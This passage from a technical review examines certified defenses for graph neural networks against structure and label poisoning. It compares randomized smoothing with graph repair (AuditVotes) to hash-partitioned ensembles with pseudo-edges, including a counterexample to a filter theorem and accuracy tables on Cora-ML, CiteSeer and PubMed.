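The noise makes the graph almost useless. On Cora-ML, it adds about 790,000 random edges to the 3,200 genuine ones that remain. The share of edges that join nodes of the same class falls from 85% to 17%, and a GCN's accuracy falls to 14.0%, no better than guessing among seven classes. Lin and colleagues saw a similarly large drop when they randomly flipped entries of the adjacency matrix for a contrastive encoder. This version reached at most 27% on attacked Cora graphs, compared with 79.4% for RES.

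AuditVotes repairs each noisy copy before classifying it. Its best variant learns a measure of feature similarity from the edges of the training graph, deletes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between similar ones. It sets the numbers of deletions and additions to match the known noise level. A filter then discards the classifier's low-confidence votes. The table gives certified accuracy against any 20 added edges.

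| Dataset | Smoothing alone | With repaired graphs | With repaired graphs and the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 14.0% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| CiteSeer | 14.7% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| PubMed | Out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Almost all the gain comes from repairing the graphs. The certificates in the middle column are also on firmer ground, because the theorem for the filter has a gap. Lai and colleagues state that any filter preserves the guarantee if the proof uses vote shares among the votes that remain. A small example contradicts this:

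- The filter keeps 10% of the copies. Copies that vote for class A make up 7% of the total, and none of them contains the pair that the attacker will connect. Copies that vote for class B make up 3%, and all of them contain it.
- Class A wins by 70% to 30%, and the printed condition certifies this prediction against one insertion.
- After the insertion, copies without the pair become rarer by a factor of 0.6/0.8, and copies with it become twice as common. Class A now gets votes from 5.25% of all copies and class B from 6%, so the prediction changes.

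Measuring vote shares among all copies, including the discarded ones, would close the gap. The effect on the Cora-ML result is probably negligible, since the filter adds only 0.1 points there.

The comparison also lacks a feature-only model. The repaired Cora-ML graphs have 92% of their edges within a class, more than the original, because the repair connects papers with similar words. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from features. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a network without edges, which reached 74.0% on Cora-ML, 70.4% on CiteSeer and 73.1% on PubMed. They used many more labels than Lai and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but AuditVotes is far ahead of this network only on PubMed.

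Lai and colleagues certify networks trained with labels. Their guarantees apply to test nodes not seen in training, and only against changes made after training.

### Partitioning the graph before training

Gosch and colleagues certify against poisoning by ensuring that each inserted edge can affect only one of many models. They assign every edge to one of several hundred groups using a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number. The assignment depends only on the features of the edge's two ends, so an attacker who changes edges cannot move any other edge to a different group. A separate graph neural network trains on each group, and the networks vote on every node.

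One inserted or deleted edge can change at most one vote, however badly it corrupts that network's training. Suppose 500 of 800 networks vote for one topic and 300 for another. Each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two, so 99 edge changes anywhere in the graph cannot overturn the result. Even a unanimous vote of 800 tolerates at most 400 edge changes, fewer than the 10% budget of 527 in the tests of CLGA on Cora.

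Plain partitioning fails because graphs have too few edges to divide. Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 800 networks leaves each with about ten edges for 2,810 papers. With more than about 30 groups of edges, the networks' vote is less accurate than a network that uses no edges.

The remedy is to give each network artificial edges, called pseudo-edges. A first GCN trains on the few real edges and predicts every node's class. The method connects pairs of nodes that the GCN confidently places in the same class, and trains a second GCN on the result. It adds at most 20 times as many edges as the original graph had. Each network's pseudo-edges are based only on its own group, so an inserted edge still affects only one vote.

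On Cora-ML, this raises clean accuracy to about 76%, compared with 74.0% for the network without edges and 78.8% for an ordinary GCN. Certified accuracy starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as the number of changes grows, so the certificate can beat the feature-only baseline by at most about two points on this graph. Even that margin may be too generous, because with about ten real edges per network, most of the gain could come from the pseudo-edges. A feature-only network could generate such edges too, and a GCN trained on those alone would be immune to any attack on the real edges.

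#### Poisoned labels

The same scheme protects against false labels if it divides the labels instead of the edges. With 80 networks on Cora-ML, each network gets about ten labels for seven classes, and accuracy falls to about 40%. Gosch and colleagues therefore add pseudo-labels. They first spread the known labels along the edges, then train a GNN and add its most confident predictions. This restores accuracy to about 80%.

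Protection against both kinds of poisoning at once is much weaker. On the small graphs, the shortage of labels and edges limits the method to around ten networks, which leaves hardly any certified accuracy against even one change. Results are better on the larger PubMed graph, with 250 networks.

#### How the certificate compares

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents *PGNNCert*, which also divides the graph and covers arbitrary changes to nodes, edges and features. When Gosch and colleagues reran it with 60 groups, its certified accuracy against edge changes was lower than that of a network without edges on every dataset.

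The method depends on homophily. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. The certificate for edges also takes too much computation to use on OGB-arXiv, although the one for labels does not. A poisoning attack made for a single GCN did little damage to the 800 networks, but nobody has designed an attack on this kind of vote, so it is unclear how far the true robustness exceeds the certified level.

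### What a certificate for poisoned contrastive training would need

RES applies to graph contrastive learning but does not cover poisoning. The certificate by Gosch and colleagues does, but they tested it only on semi-supervised networks. Its proof does not depend on how each network is trained, so a defender could train a contrastive encoder and a classifier on each group of edges and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote.

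Partitioning depends on pseudo-edges from a network trained with labels. A defender without labels could instead connect papers with similar words, but with about ten real edges per group, the encoder would then learn almost entirely from features.

The vote would also produce class labels rather than embeddings. Separately trained encoders can store the same information in different coordinates, so averaging their embeddings without aligning them is meaningless. Each new task would need hundreds of new classifiers, and the defender would lose the main convenience of contrastive training, a single set of embeddings for many uses.
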